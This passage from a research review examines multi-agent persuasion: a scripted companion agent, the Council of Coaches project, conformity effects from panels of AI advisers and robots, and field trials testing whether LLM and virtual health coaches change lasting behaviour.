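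After the conversation, participants rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each message, and these ratings suggest why the benefit was limited. During the first two turns, while Yuu was still sceptical, people in the groups where it later agreed were less accepting than people who had no companion. Their acceptance then jumped at the third turn, when Yuu agreed. Yuu's agreement may have been partly making up for the acceptance lost through its earlier doubts. A companion that began undecided might do better, but it might also be a less convincing example of somebody changing their mind.

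The method may have caused part of the jump. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded in ten examples, and had to get seven right. This probably made them watch for Yuu's change of mind. When they later rated their own messages, they had the whole conversation in front of them and could see where Yuu had given in.

The attitude measure also has a flaw. Before the conversation, people reported what they did, such as how often they usually ate three meals a day, but afterwards they reported what they would like to do. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so their scores could rise even if the conversation had no effect. Since every group answered the same questions, this affects the size of the changes more than the differences between groups.

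It is less clear why the chat helped. It may have made people feel closer to Yuu, as the researchers intended, but it also made the session longer and got people thinking about another habit they wanted to improve. Adding a group that had a similar chat with an agent that then left would help separate these explanations. The experiment also had no group in which Yuu held out without chatting with people first, so it can't show whether getting to know a companion makes its refusal more damaging.

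If closeness to the other listener explains Sasaki and Inaba's result, it adds to the mixed evidence on rapport. In Schulman and Bickmore's experiment, the exercise agent Elizabeth was less persuasive when she made small talk before arguing her case. Sasaki and Inaba's participants got to know the other listener instead, and people may be less suspicious of a friendly companion than of a friendly persuader. However, the companion's change of mind was scripted, so the technique may be deceptive.

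Ratings of the persuader again followed a different pattern from attitude change. People rated the persuader as more persuasive when Yuu was won over than when Yuu held out, by 0.37 points out of 5 with the chat and 0.40 without it. The chat had no detectable effect on these ratings, although it did affect attitudes.

### When more persuaders put people off

A companion is at least nominally on the user's side, but several agents that all argue for the same thing can leave the user feeling outnumbered. In a 2009 study by Fujiwara and colleagues, cited in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, adding more persuaders who simply pushed their view made participants feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. Sasaki and Inaba gave Yuu the role of a listener partly to avoid this problem.

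Adding persuaders doesn't always have this effect. In the film experiment, people found two agents warmer and more helpful than one. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that several agents shifted people's opinions on social issues more than one agent did, even though people felt more social pressure. Pressure can lead people to comply or resist, and the outcome may depend on how large and united the group is. A film recommendation also threatens people's freedom less than three coaches telling them to lose weight.

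### The Council of Coaches

The film experiment was part of Council of Coaches, a European research project that built a group of virtual health coaches mainly for older people. The experiment gave some evidence that users would welcome a group. Of the people who saw a single agent, 39 per cent said they would have preferred several with different perspectives, while 16 per cent preferred one.

The coaches appear together in a virtual living room, and the user picks replies from a menu. Olivia covers physical activity, François nutrition, Emma social life and Helen mental fitness. Carlos is a peer with no professional expertise, and a small robot called Coda runs the help desk. Users with diabetes or chronic pain get an extra coach for their condition.

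Beinema, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Agents United*, describe the software that organises these conversations:

1. One program chooses the topic. Each coach has a branching list of topics, and the program scores them using sensor data, earlier conversations and the user's goals. If the user has no exercise goal, setting one becomes more relevant.
2. Another program works out which moves are allowed next. A question can lead to an answer or another question, for example, and the available moves include arguments, counterarguments and proposals. The researchers based these patterns partly on recorded consultations between health professionals and actors playing patients.
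3. An interaction manager gives one of the coaches the turn, has the animated figure speak, and passes the user's reply back to the program that chooses the next move.

When a user sets a walking goal, for instance, Olivia might suggest 7,500 steps a day, and Emma might add that group activities help people stay motivated. Emma acts as a co-persuader, but she gives a reason from her own field instead of repeating Olivia's.

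The coaches can also disagree. In the weight-loss discussion that Huizing and colleagues tested, the next coach to speak commented on the previous coach's tip and stressed the importance of their own. The previous coach replied with mild criticism and asked the new speaker to explain. They disagreed about priorities, such as whether to start with sugar or jogging, but did not dispute each other's facts.

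The coaches disagree to give the user alternatives to choose from, whereas the two agents in the film experiment always ended up favouring the same film. Kantharaju, Pease and colleagues (2019) write in *Integrating argumentation with social conversation between multiple virtual coaches* that the project's main challenges include how best to use such arguments and how to present the different perspectives.

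### What the evaluations found

Huizing and colleagues tested whether the disagreements helped. Thirty-eight people at a Dutch university each had two sessions with Harm, François and a fitness coach called Alexa. The coaches gave the same six tips in both sessions, but in one they took turns and in the other they argued for 20 to 30 seconds between tips. Half the participants had the session with arguments first.

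The arguments made no significant difference to any of seven ratings of the coaches and their coaching. People reported slightly more commitment to their chosen tip after the session with arguments, by 0.27 points out of 7 in one half of the sample and 0.16 in the other, but the paper reports no significance test for these differences. Of the 38 people, 28 chose the same tip both times, and the researchers did not check whether anyone followed their tip.

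Only 14 people correctly identified the difference between the sessions, so this was a weak test of disagreement. Ten of those 14 preferred the session with arguments. But some participants found the exchanges aggressive and competitive, and three complained that the coaches talked more to each other than to them.

Kantharaju and Pelachaud, in *Evaluation of Multi-party Virtual Agents*, tested the opposite, whether the coaches seemed to get on. Twenty people first tried a version with four coaches and found them friendly, but the way the coaches looked around seemed false to some. The researchers then trained a program on recordings of close-knit groups to make the coaches look at each other, smile and nod as people in such groups do.

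In the study, 32 people over 50 with a chronic illness watched videos of either these coaches or coaches who moved at random. They rated both groups of coaches as equally persuasive, and trust did not differ significantly. But viewers did not clearly see the first group as more close-knit, so the study can't show whether a more united group would be more persuasive.

The longest test took place in people's homes. Hurmuz, Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a virtual coaching system eHealth intervention*, gave 51 Dutch adults with an average age of 65 access to the coaches for four weeks, with the option of four more. Forty-four people used the system in the first week, 22 in the fourth and 7 in the eighth. Participants rated its usability at 51.4 out of 100 on average. Thirty people said they would not recommend it, and 12 said they would.

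The most common complaint was that the advice was too general. "It is good to exercise, yeah I know that too," said one participant. Others found the coaches childish or patronising. People most often named Olivia as their favourite, mainly because of her concrete tips and feedback, and she also had the most material. Carlos was the least popular, partly because he had little to say. This points to a practical drawback of using several scripted agents, since the writers had to divide 160 dialogues among the coaches. An LLM could reduce this problem.

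Participants' average step counts rose, but not significantly, and there was no control group. Hurmuz and colleagues emphasise that 41 of 47 people had a meaningful improvement in at least one measure of health. But the researchers tracked about 15 measures at three points in time, so most people would probably improve on at least one by chance. Many participants were also active and healthy to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

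The study had no group with a single coach, so it can't show whether several coaches work better than one. Its published plan, *User Experience and Potential Health Effects*, had already stated that several coaches are more effective because of vicarious persuasion. Hurmuz and colleagues cite the film experiment as the basis for this idea, but that experiment found no significant difference in how far people changed their ratings. A fair test would give some users the full council and others a single coach who gives all the same advice.

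## Agreement and dissent in groups of agents

The coaches in the Council of Coaches disagreed so that users could choose between them. A designer might instead have several agents give the same advice, in the hope that users will go along with it. Psychologists call this conformity, which means changing what one says or does to match other people.

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people agree with a group. Normative influence means agreeing to fit in or avoid disapproval, as when a diner skips dessert because nobody else at the table is having any. Informational influence means agreeing because other people's views seem to be evidence of what is true, as when a passenger sees everyone leave the train and concludes that it goes no further. Normative influence should weaken when people answer in private, and informational influence should weaken when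 they learn that the others know no more than they do.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant sat with six to eight others who secretly worked for Asch and, in most rounds, all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of these rounds, and that 44 close replications averaged 25 per cent. Their own replication, with 210 people in Switzerland, found 33 per cent. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that textbooks tend to stress the conformity, although Asch's participants answered independently most of the time and some never gave in.

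Researchers usually treat the experiment as a test of normative influence, because the right answer is easy to see. In later versions, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group, and a single dissenter among the others greatly reduced conformity. Increasing the majority beyond about four people made little difference. But some participants may have doubted what they saw, which would be informational influence. When Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers, errors fell only to 25 per cent, so the wish to fit in may not explain all of them. With political statements instead of lines, 38 per cent of answers conformed.

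### Why five copies are not five witnesses

Agreement among several people is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a user asks five agents a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 70 per cent of the time. If all five say yes, the probability that they are right is about 99 per cent if they answered independently, but only 70 per cent if four of them copied the first.

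| How the agents reach their answers | Chance all five are right | Chance all five are wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 16.8% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| Independently half the time, otherwise all repeating one answer | 43.4% | 15.1% | 74.2% |
| Always repeating one answer | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Five independent agents are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence, but five copies of one source are no more reliable than a single agent. Even if the agents copy only half the time, their agreement adds just four percentage points to the reliability of a single agent, because most unanimous answers come from copying.

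Agents that run on the same LLM are probably neither fully independent nor copies of each other. Different instructions and some randomness vary their replies, but the agents learned from the same data and are likely to share its errors. Using different LLMs makes agents more independent, but less so if they see each other's answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which all eleven models conformed to other agents, though larger ones were more independent. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), LLMs in a group discussion moved towards their peers' answers more than people did, and a mistaken majority could quickly override the agent with the best answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six LLMs tended to conform more when they voted in public.

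Designers often tell persuasive agents what to argue for. Agreement among such agents is then no evidence for their position, since they would have agreed whatever the truth was. Their arguments may still be good, and a user can judge those on their merits.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Tianqi Song and colleagues tested whether the number of agents influences users when the arguments stay the same. They analysed responses from 93 people who chatted by text with one, three or five agents about self-driving cars and about whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Every group read the same scripted arguments, divided among the agents.

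When the agents opposed the participants, those who met three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who met one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one, and three were more persuasive than one only when the topic was video games, not self-driving cars. When the agents supported the participants, five agents made opinions more extreme than three did.

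People felt more obliged to agree with five agents than with one, with average ratings of about 3.8 and 3.0 out of 7. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The agent hosting the discussion probably added to this feeling by pointing out that the others all agreed. But ratings of informational influence did not reliably rise with the number of agents. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself, which would be reasonable if the agents were copies of each other.

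The ratings are a weak test of that idea. One item asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and people could say yes whether they had learned something or given in to pressure. The greater pressure doesn't show that normative influence changed opinions either, because people gave their final opinions in a questionnaire afterwards, when they had less reason to please the agents. The change of speaker may instead have held their attention, as Harkins and Petty proposed for human speakers. With about 31 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It can't establish that five agents persuade less than three.

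### A united majority, a lone opponent and a gradual conversion

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, kept the number of agents at three and varied which of them agreed with the user. Their 127 participants each discussed a factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a question of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. All agents ran on GPT-4o. After each of four rounds, participants reported their opinion and confidence.

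In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. A third group started the same way as the second, but one supporter began opposing the participant in the third round and the other in the fourth. The table gives the results for factual claims, averaged over the four rounds and calculated from the published estimates. Each scale spans 100 points.

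| Agents' positions | Distance from starting opinion | Net movement towards the opposing side | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| One opposes, two support | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| One opposes, then two, then three | 18 | 3 | 20 |

Opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, but not always towards the agents' view. Some people became surer of their original view, and many went back and forth. Net movement towards the opposing side was about the same with three opponents as with one, and it did not differ reliably between groups in any round.

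On questions of value, opinions moved by about 11 points in every group, so the agents' agreement made no detectable difference.

The lone opponent, often described as a dissenter, plays a different role from the dissenter in Asch's experiments, who broke up a majority that opposed the participant. Here the participant already had two allies, whose support may be what slowed the change.

The gradual conversion appears to have raised people's confidence, but much of the final difference may have arisen before any agent changed sides. By the last round, people who had watched the conversion were 0.77 standard deviations more confident about factual claims than those who faced a lone opponent throughout. One person who watched it said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." However, the two groups had the same arrangement of agents for the first two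 rounds, and they already differed by 0.59 standard deviations after the second. That earlier gap was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Panels that can be right or wrong

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied advisers that were meant to give correct answers, unlike Song's and Lee's agents, which took whichever side the experiment required. The 348 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. Each time, they made a prediction, read the advice and then decided again.

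Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and GPT-4o explained the tree's predictions in plain language. Every tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but different trees got different cases wrong. Their errors were therefore partly independent, so agreement among the trees was some evidence that they were right.

Before seeing advice, people were right 64 per cent of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64 to 68 per cent. Three advisers did not reliably improve predictions about reoffending, and five were not reliably better than one on any task.

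Agreement within a panel affected people more than its size did. The following figures are for panels of three.

| Task | Switched to the majority's answer: unanimous panel | Switched: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous panel | Kept: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

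On the income task, people who had the right answer abandoned it about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba call this overreliance. Following the advisers may still have been reasonable, because unanimous panels were usually right and participants couldn't know when they were wrong. On the other two tasks, people's predictions improved after they read unanimous advice.

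The researchers did not assign agreement at random, so whether a panel agreed also depended on the case. Some of the effect of unanimity may therefore come from the kinds of cases on which advisers agreed.

In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67 to 38 per cent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 per cent on the dating task. When the advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba think these splits confused people, which would help explain why five advisers were no better than one.

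Another 88 participants received advice from panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These advisers seemed more human, but people relied on them no more than on the plain panels. Photographs are a weak form of embodiment, so a group of talking virtual humans might have a different effect.

### Whether the task explains the conflict

Song and colleagues conclude that agreement among agents creates pressure without seeming more informative, but Tsuchiya and Baba call their results a counterexample. The obvious explanation is that the tasks differed. Other opinions are more useful for predicting someone's income, which can be checked, than for deciding whether self-driving cars should be allowed. Lee and Lee's experiment supports this explanation, because the same people used the same kind of agents for both sorts of question, and unanimity mattered only for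 questions of fact.

Besides using different tasks, the studies measured influence differently. Song relied on people's own reports of what had influenced them, while Tsuchiya and Baba recorded whether people changed their answers. People often can't say what changed their minds, so informational influence might have gone unreported in Song's study. The advisers in the prediction tasks also sometimes disagreed with each other, which gave people a reason to take notice when the advisers agreed.

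Tsuchiya and Baba's evidence about motives is less convincing than their evidence about behaviour. People who thought the AI was more intelligent switched more often in two of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and people who felt more pressure did so in one. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests. Some participants said they treated the panel as a vote. Tsuchiya and Baba contrast this with conformity, but counting votes to find the most likely answer is itself a form of informational influence.

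A more direct test would be to tell half the users that all the agents run on one LLM and share their sources. This should reduce the effect of the agents' agreement more if users treat agreement as evidence than if they are responding to social pressure. None of the three experiments included this comparison.

The reasons a single agent gives may also matter more than how many agents agree. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some people heard six others on a video call all choose the answer that most people reject. Others heard one supposed AI choose it, either with no explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The AI that gave reasons swayed people nearly as much as the six humans did, and 0.80 standard deviations more than the AI that gave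 none. A hidden person played recordings as the AI's answers, so the experiment tested how people responded to what they believed was an AI.

### Robots in Asch's experiment

According to the social-actors account, people apply social habits to machines automatically, so a group of robots should also produce conformity. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested this with Asch's line-judging task and three small humanoid robots. Sixty adults answered alone, after three people or after three robots. When the people gave wrong answers, adults made more errors, and 83 per cent of those errors matched the group's answer. Adults did about as well after the robots' wrong answers as they did alone.

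Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine. The children made more mistakes when the robots were wrong, and 74 per cent of these mistakes matched the robots' answer. They did no worse when the robots were right, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. The experiment had no group with human peers, so it can't show whether children conform to robots as much as to other children. The children may have wanted to fit in, trusted the robots' eyesight or assumed that an adult had put the robots in charge, and the experiment can't show which. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites research in which younger children conformed to other people more when they answered aloud than when they pointed in private.

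The finding for adults fits an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, in which participants did not conform to a group of four robots, whether the lines were clear or ambiguous. But *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites a study by Salomons and colleagues in which adults did conform to a group of robots in a different version of the task. Vollmer's study also had only 20 adults in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect of robots.

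Adults may care little about what robots think of them but still use a robot's answer when they are unsure of their own, which would reconcile these results. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes a study that separated the two kinds of influence. People had more normative influence than computers or robots did, but all three had similar informational influence. This agrees with the results of the prediction tasks but not with Song's finding that agents created pressure. Song's agents held a conversation and praised each other's points, which may have made them seem more like a social group than robots that named a line in turn.

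### How users recognise a coordinated group

Song and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of five agents to reactance. On this account, users take disagreement from three agents as a sign that a view deserves attention, but feel that five are trying to take away their choice. The experiment did not measure reactance, and participants' comments about feeling left out are only indirect evidence for it. The five-agent group was also younger, averaging 32 years old compared with about 39 in the other groups, but this probably doesn't explain the weaker effect, since younger people tended, if anything, to move further towards the agents' views.

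People may also resist because they suspect the agents are working together. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee examined the written comments from their experiment. Participants inferred coordination when the agents repeated themselves, ignored what the user had said or sounded scripted. Some then held more firmly to their original view. "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" one wrote.

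Some participants also distrusted agents that agreed with them, dismissing them as "yes-men". They saw the lone opponent as more independent, particularly when it gave details they could check. When agents changed sides without explaining why, some people suspected, correctly, that the change had been arranged.

Participants also trusted a group with one agent that disagreed with them and two that agreed more than a group in which every agent disagreed (about 4.7 versus 3.5 out of 7). They rated the one dissenting agent only slightly lower than the other two, so agreement alone does not explain the higher trust.

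These cues do not reliably show whether agents are independent. One LLM can write in three styles, while three separate experts may sound repetitive because the evidence supports one conclusion. A designer could hide coordination between agents by varying their wording, which raises the ethical problem of staged consensus. Lee and Lee propose that the interface show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and that agents change position only when they have evidence from outside the group. They have not yet tested whether users who see this information give the agents' agreement less weight.

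## Whether persuasion becomes lasting behaviour change

A user who has just agreed with a whole panel of virtual coaches may still take the bus the next morning. Behaviour change is a difference in what somebody regularly does that lasts beyond the conversation that prompted it. It is easy to confuse with other outcomes that are quicker to produce:

- One-off compliance means doing what an agent asks once, such as signing a petition or giving to a charity.
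- An intention may come to nothing.
- Continued use means that people keep opening the program. Someone can chat with a walking coach every evening from the sofa.

### From agreement to action

A user persuaded to walk more may lack the opportunity, because they work nights or have nowhere safe to walk. They may also take the bus out of habit, or forget to walk. Another argument for walking won't remove any of these obstacles. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the versions of the LLM that people said they learned most from changed opinions more but did not get more signatures.

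Agents that aim at behaviour therefore add techniques that psychologists developed for human counselling:

- Goal setting turns "walk more" into a target such as 7,000 steps a day. Research cited in *Bloom* suggests that goals work best when they are personally meaningful, realistic and challenging enough.
- Self-monitoring means that users keep a record of what they do, often with a phone or watch that counts for them.
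- Feedback compares the record with the goal, as when a coach points out that yesterday's walk fell 800 steps short.
- Planning settles when, where and how the person will act, and what they will do if something gets in the way. One Bloom user worked out with the app's LLM coach that they could walk around a shopping mall when it rained.

None of these techniques needs a virtual human. An ordinary app can set a goal, count steps and send a reminder, so a trial of a virtual coach has to show what the coach adds.

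### Gabby and the early health agents

Timothy Bickmore's exercise agents combined such techniques with relational design. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that social and empathic conversation can strengthen the alliance between user and agent and can get older adults to walk more in the short term.

Bickmore also helped build Gabby, an animated African American woman who gives health advice to Black women in the United States before they become pregnant. Like other early health coaches, Gabby follows a script. She helps users set goals, suggests ways round problems, gives them homework and asks how it went. The researchers randomly assigned 528 women aged 18 to 34 to either a year's access to Gabby or a letter that listed their health risks and encouraged them to see a clinician.

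Interviewers telephoned the women and asked which of five stages they had reached for each risk. The stages come from the transtheoretical model of behaviour change: precontemplation (not thinking about changing), contemplation (thinking about it), preparation, action and maintenance (keeping the change up). After six months, women in the Gabby group said they had reached action or maintenance for 50.0 per cent of their risks, compared with 42.7 per cent in the letter group. The Gabby group was still ahead after twelve months.

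In *Using Health Information Technology to Engage African American Women on Nutrition*, Gardiner, Bickmore and colleagues (2021) looked separately at the 480 women with at least one diet or supplement risk, such as eating too few vegetables or taking no folic acid.

| Nutrition risks on which women reported action or maintenance | Gabby | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| After six months | 52.8% | 42.8% |
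| After twelve months | 61.8% | 53.9% |

The difference was statistically significant at six months but not at twelve. The gap narrowed because the letter group improved while women with Gabby held their gains. The twelve-month estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one at six months, so these figures don't show that the effect faded.

Missing data are a bigger problem. At six months, the researchers had complete answers from 48 per cent of the Gabby group and 61 per cent of the letter group. Uneven dropout can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose 100 people use a walking coach, 100 get a leaflet, and 30 in each group take up walking, so the coach works no better than the leaflet. If 40 of the non-walkers in the coach group drop out of the study, but only ten in the leaflet group do, then 50 per cent of the remaining coach users are walking (30 of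 60), against 33 per cent of the remaining leaflet readers (30 of 90).

Gardiner and colleagues compared the women with missing data in the two groups and found no significant differences in age, income or education. That is reassuring, but more of the missing women in one group could still have given up trying to change.

The outcome also combines habits with single acts. The groups differed clearly on only one individual risk, eating fish more than twice a week, and the goal for that risk was to talk to a doctor about safe amounts, which takes one conversation. Gabby seemed to help most with changes that women were already contemplating. They moved forward on 75.0 per cent of these with Gabby and 52.1 per cent with the letter, but the paper gives the p-value as .006 in one place and .056 in another, so this result needs confirming.

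The researchers asked the 240 women in the Gabby group to log in at least every two weeks, but the median was only six logins in a year, and 42 women never used the program. Women who logged in more often reported more change, but they may have been keener to change from the start.

### The 2020 review and its comparison groups

Chattopadhyay found a small average benefit from virtual humans in health, but this is weak evidence of lasting change. Only 11 of the 26 studies followed people over time, for one to six months, and 5 of the 26 lost more than a fifth of their participants. The review's prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect of 95 per cent of similar new studies, runs from −0.55 to 0.88 standard deviations. A new virtual coach could therefore plausibly have any effect from leaving people clearly worse off than the control group to helping them a great deal.

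One of the most favourable results came from a trial of an exercise agent that inactive, low-income older adults used on a computer at a community centre. The outcome assessors knew which participants had used the agent, which may have influenced the results.

Most of the studies compared a virtual human with usual care, such as a therapist's visit or standard educational material. Only five compared it with a text chatbot or another kind of conversational agent. The Gabby trial cannot isolate the virtual human's effect either, because its control group received a letter rather than a year of counselling. If that group had received the same counselling as text, the trial could have shown whether the animated figure mattered. Chattopadhyay concludes that it is too early to say how much of the benefit comes from a human-like appearance.

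Text chatbots built before LLMs also had some success. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which such chatbots raised activity by an average of 735 steps a day, or roughly seven minutes of walking. Another review, cited in *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025), found small to moderate effects on exercise, diet and sleep, but these effects tended not to last.

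### What LLM coaches have changed so far

Much of the newer research stops short of measuring behaviour. Meyer and Elsweiler (2025), in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, ran a randomised trial of a GPT-4 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, and found that short conversations made people more ready to change. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68 per cent of 632 people preferred exercise messages written by an LLM to those written by human experts, but people may prefer a message without exercising more because of it.

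Li and colleagues describe two results that similarly leave open whether people smoked or drank less. In the first, a chatbot with generated replies made smokers more ready to quit, and more confident that they could, than a version without such replies. The second involved an older system, a virtual counsellor for heavy drinkers, which people accepted more readily when it showed empathy.

*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations of LLMs in nutrition judged the programs' output without measuring its effects on users. It reports a randomised trial meant to measure those effects, with a disappointing result.

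Four studies, including *Bloom* and the study by Li and colleagues, followed what people did for three weeks or longer. Of the other two, *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kornfield, 2024) studied mindfulness exercises, and *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) studied walking.

| Study | People | Length | What it compared | Behaviour | Result |
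|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornfield | 54 | 3 weeks | An agent that informed and one that prompted reflection | Doing the exercises | Only the informing agent clearly increased it |
| *Bloom* | 54 | 4 weeks | The same app with and without an LLM | Activity recorded by a watch | Both groups more active, no LLM advantage |
| Li and colleagues | 33 began, 13 analysed | 6 weeks | Three levels of empathy | Steps that users reported | No reliable difference |
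| Silacci and colleagues | 280 began, 128 analysed | 3 months, then 3 more without the partner | An AI partner, a human partner or none | Steps recorded by a phone | No reliable difference between an AI partner and none |

Kornfield's study shows that intentions can be a misleading guide to behaviour. Both agents made people more willing to practise mindfulness, but only one clearly increased how much they practised. That agent differed from the other in both its information and its friendly persona, so either could have made the difference.

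The *Bloom* trial shows why a strong comparison group matters. Some participants used an app with an LLM coach and others used a version without the LLM, and both groups became much more active. Across the two groups, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36 to 72 per cent. Without the comparison group, these gains could have been attributed to the LLM. The share who met the recommendation rose from 31 to 74 per cent with the LLM and from 41 to 71 per cent without it, while average daily exercise time rose no more with the LLM than without it. The version without the LLM still let people make weekly plans, sent reminders and grew a garden on the phone's screen as they completed activities. In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited these features, including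 one user of the LLM version who said, "If I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen."

Part of the improvement may not have come from either app. The trial ran in May and June, so the earlier months included the end of winter, and the participants had volunteered for a study about exercise.

People with the LLM coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other participants but did not become more active than them, so continued use is a poor measure of behaviour change. Their step counts rose less at first but held up slightly better from week to week. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that the coach's effect on people's beliefs about exercise might help them keep exercising for longer, but they did not follow participants past the fourth week.

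Silacci and colleagues ran the longest of these trials. Students in Switzerland had a goal of 10,000 steps a day, and some had a partner they could message and whose progress they could see. The AI partner, Alex, ran on GPT-4o and appeared as either a human or a cyborg. An LLM also generated Alex's step counts, which were meant to challenge students without discouraging them. Students with a human partner walked more than those with the cyborg, during the three months with partners and in the three months afterwards. No other two groups differed reliably, so students with either version of Alex did not clearly walk more than those exercising alone.

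The trial can't rule out a benefit from AI partners. More than half the students dropped out of the step measurements, and the researchers had expected only a 62 per cent chance of detecting even a medium-to-large effect. Students without a partner had the same goal and could also track their progress, so the trial tested what a partner adds to having a goal and tracking progress, which may already help. The advantage of human partners is also uncertain, because the analysis allowed for repeated measurements of each student but apparently not for partners influencing each other's step counts. This omission would make the difference look more certain than it is.

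In the study by Li and colleagues, people reported taking more steps the longer they took part, whichever version of the chatbot they used, while their intention to follow its advice fell slightly. Intention and behaviour can therefore move in opposite directions. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the steps were self-reported, so the rise may have come from the season, from keeping a record or from wanting to look good.

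At least one small trial did find an effect. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a pilot trial by Oh and colleagues (2025) in which people who kept talking with a relational chatbot were more active than a control group, though it had only 36 participants.

Phones and watches make steps the easiest behaviour to measure objectively, although a phone misses any steps its owner takes without it. Diet, smoking and drinking are harder to measure, but researchers could check purchases, test smokers' breath for carbon monoxide or measure folate in the blood of women who say they take supplements. None of the trials described here confirmed a change in any of these ways.

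Even a change in behaviour may not achieve its purpose. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o once and readily followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

### How long the effects last

An effect can last because the agent is still reminding people what to do, or because they have formed a habit and no longer need reminders. Only a follow-up after the agent has been removed can separate the two. Silacci and colleagues provided one by switching off the app's social features after three months. Gabby remained available for the whole year, so the twelve-month results can't show whether any changes would have lasted without her. The two-month follow-up of the packaging experiment has a similar problem, since some people had talked with their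 agent again by then.

Changes in attitude usually shrink over time. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the LLM's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants had another chance to give about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the LLM nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on their decisions.

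Not all studies find such a decline. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks as at first. That result is based on about 45 people and only just reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. It also concerns judgements, which people can keep without doing anything, unlike a walking habit, which takes daily effort.

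Novelty can make an agent look better in a short trial than it would over a year. During the four-week *Bloom* trial, the app's usability ratings fell by 11.6 points out of 100 with the LLM and by 4.7 without it. Bickmore advises varying what agents say and do if people will use them for a long time. LLMs ought to make this easier, but one user complained of the LLM coach, "I feel like it says the same thing every time."

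### Which features researchers have tested in the field

Most design choices studied in the laboratory remain untested over weeks or months. The field trials of LLM coaches varied how much empathy the coach showed, whether it gave information or prompted reflection, and whether an AI partner looked like a human or a cyborg. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day trial that compared five ways of choosing daily messages, including random selection, selection by an LLM, and selection by a program that learns which type of message works in which circumstances.

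None of these trials compared the same LLM coach with and without a face or voice. The packaging experiment suggests that a talking figure can influence a choice made a few minutes later, but a designer can't infer from this whether the figure will still help in the third month. It might give people a reason to come back, or they might tire of waiting for it to finish speaking.

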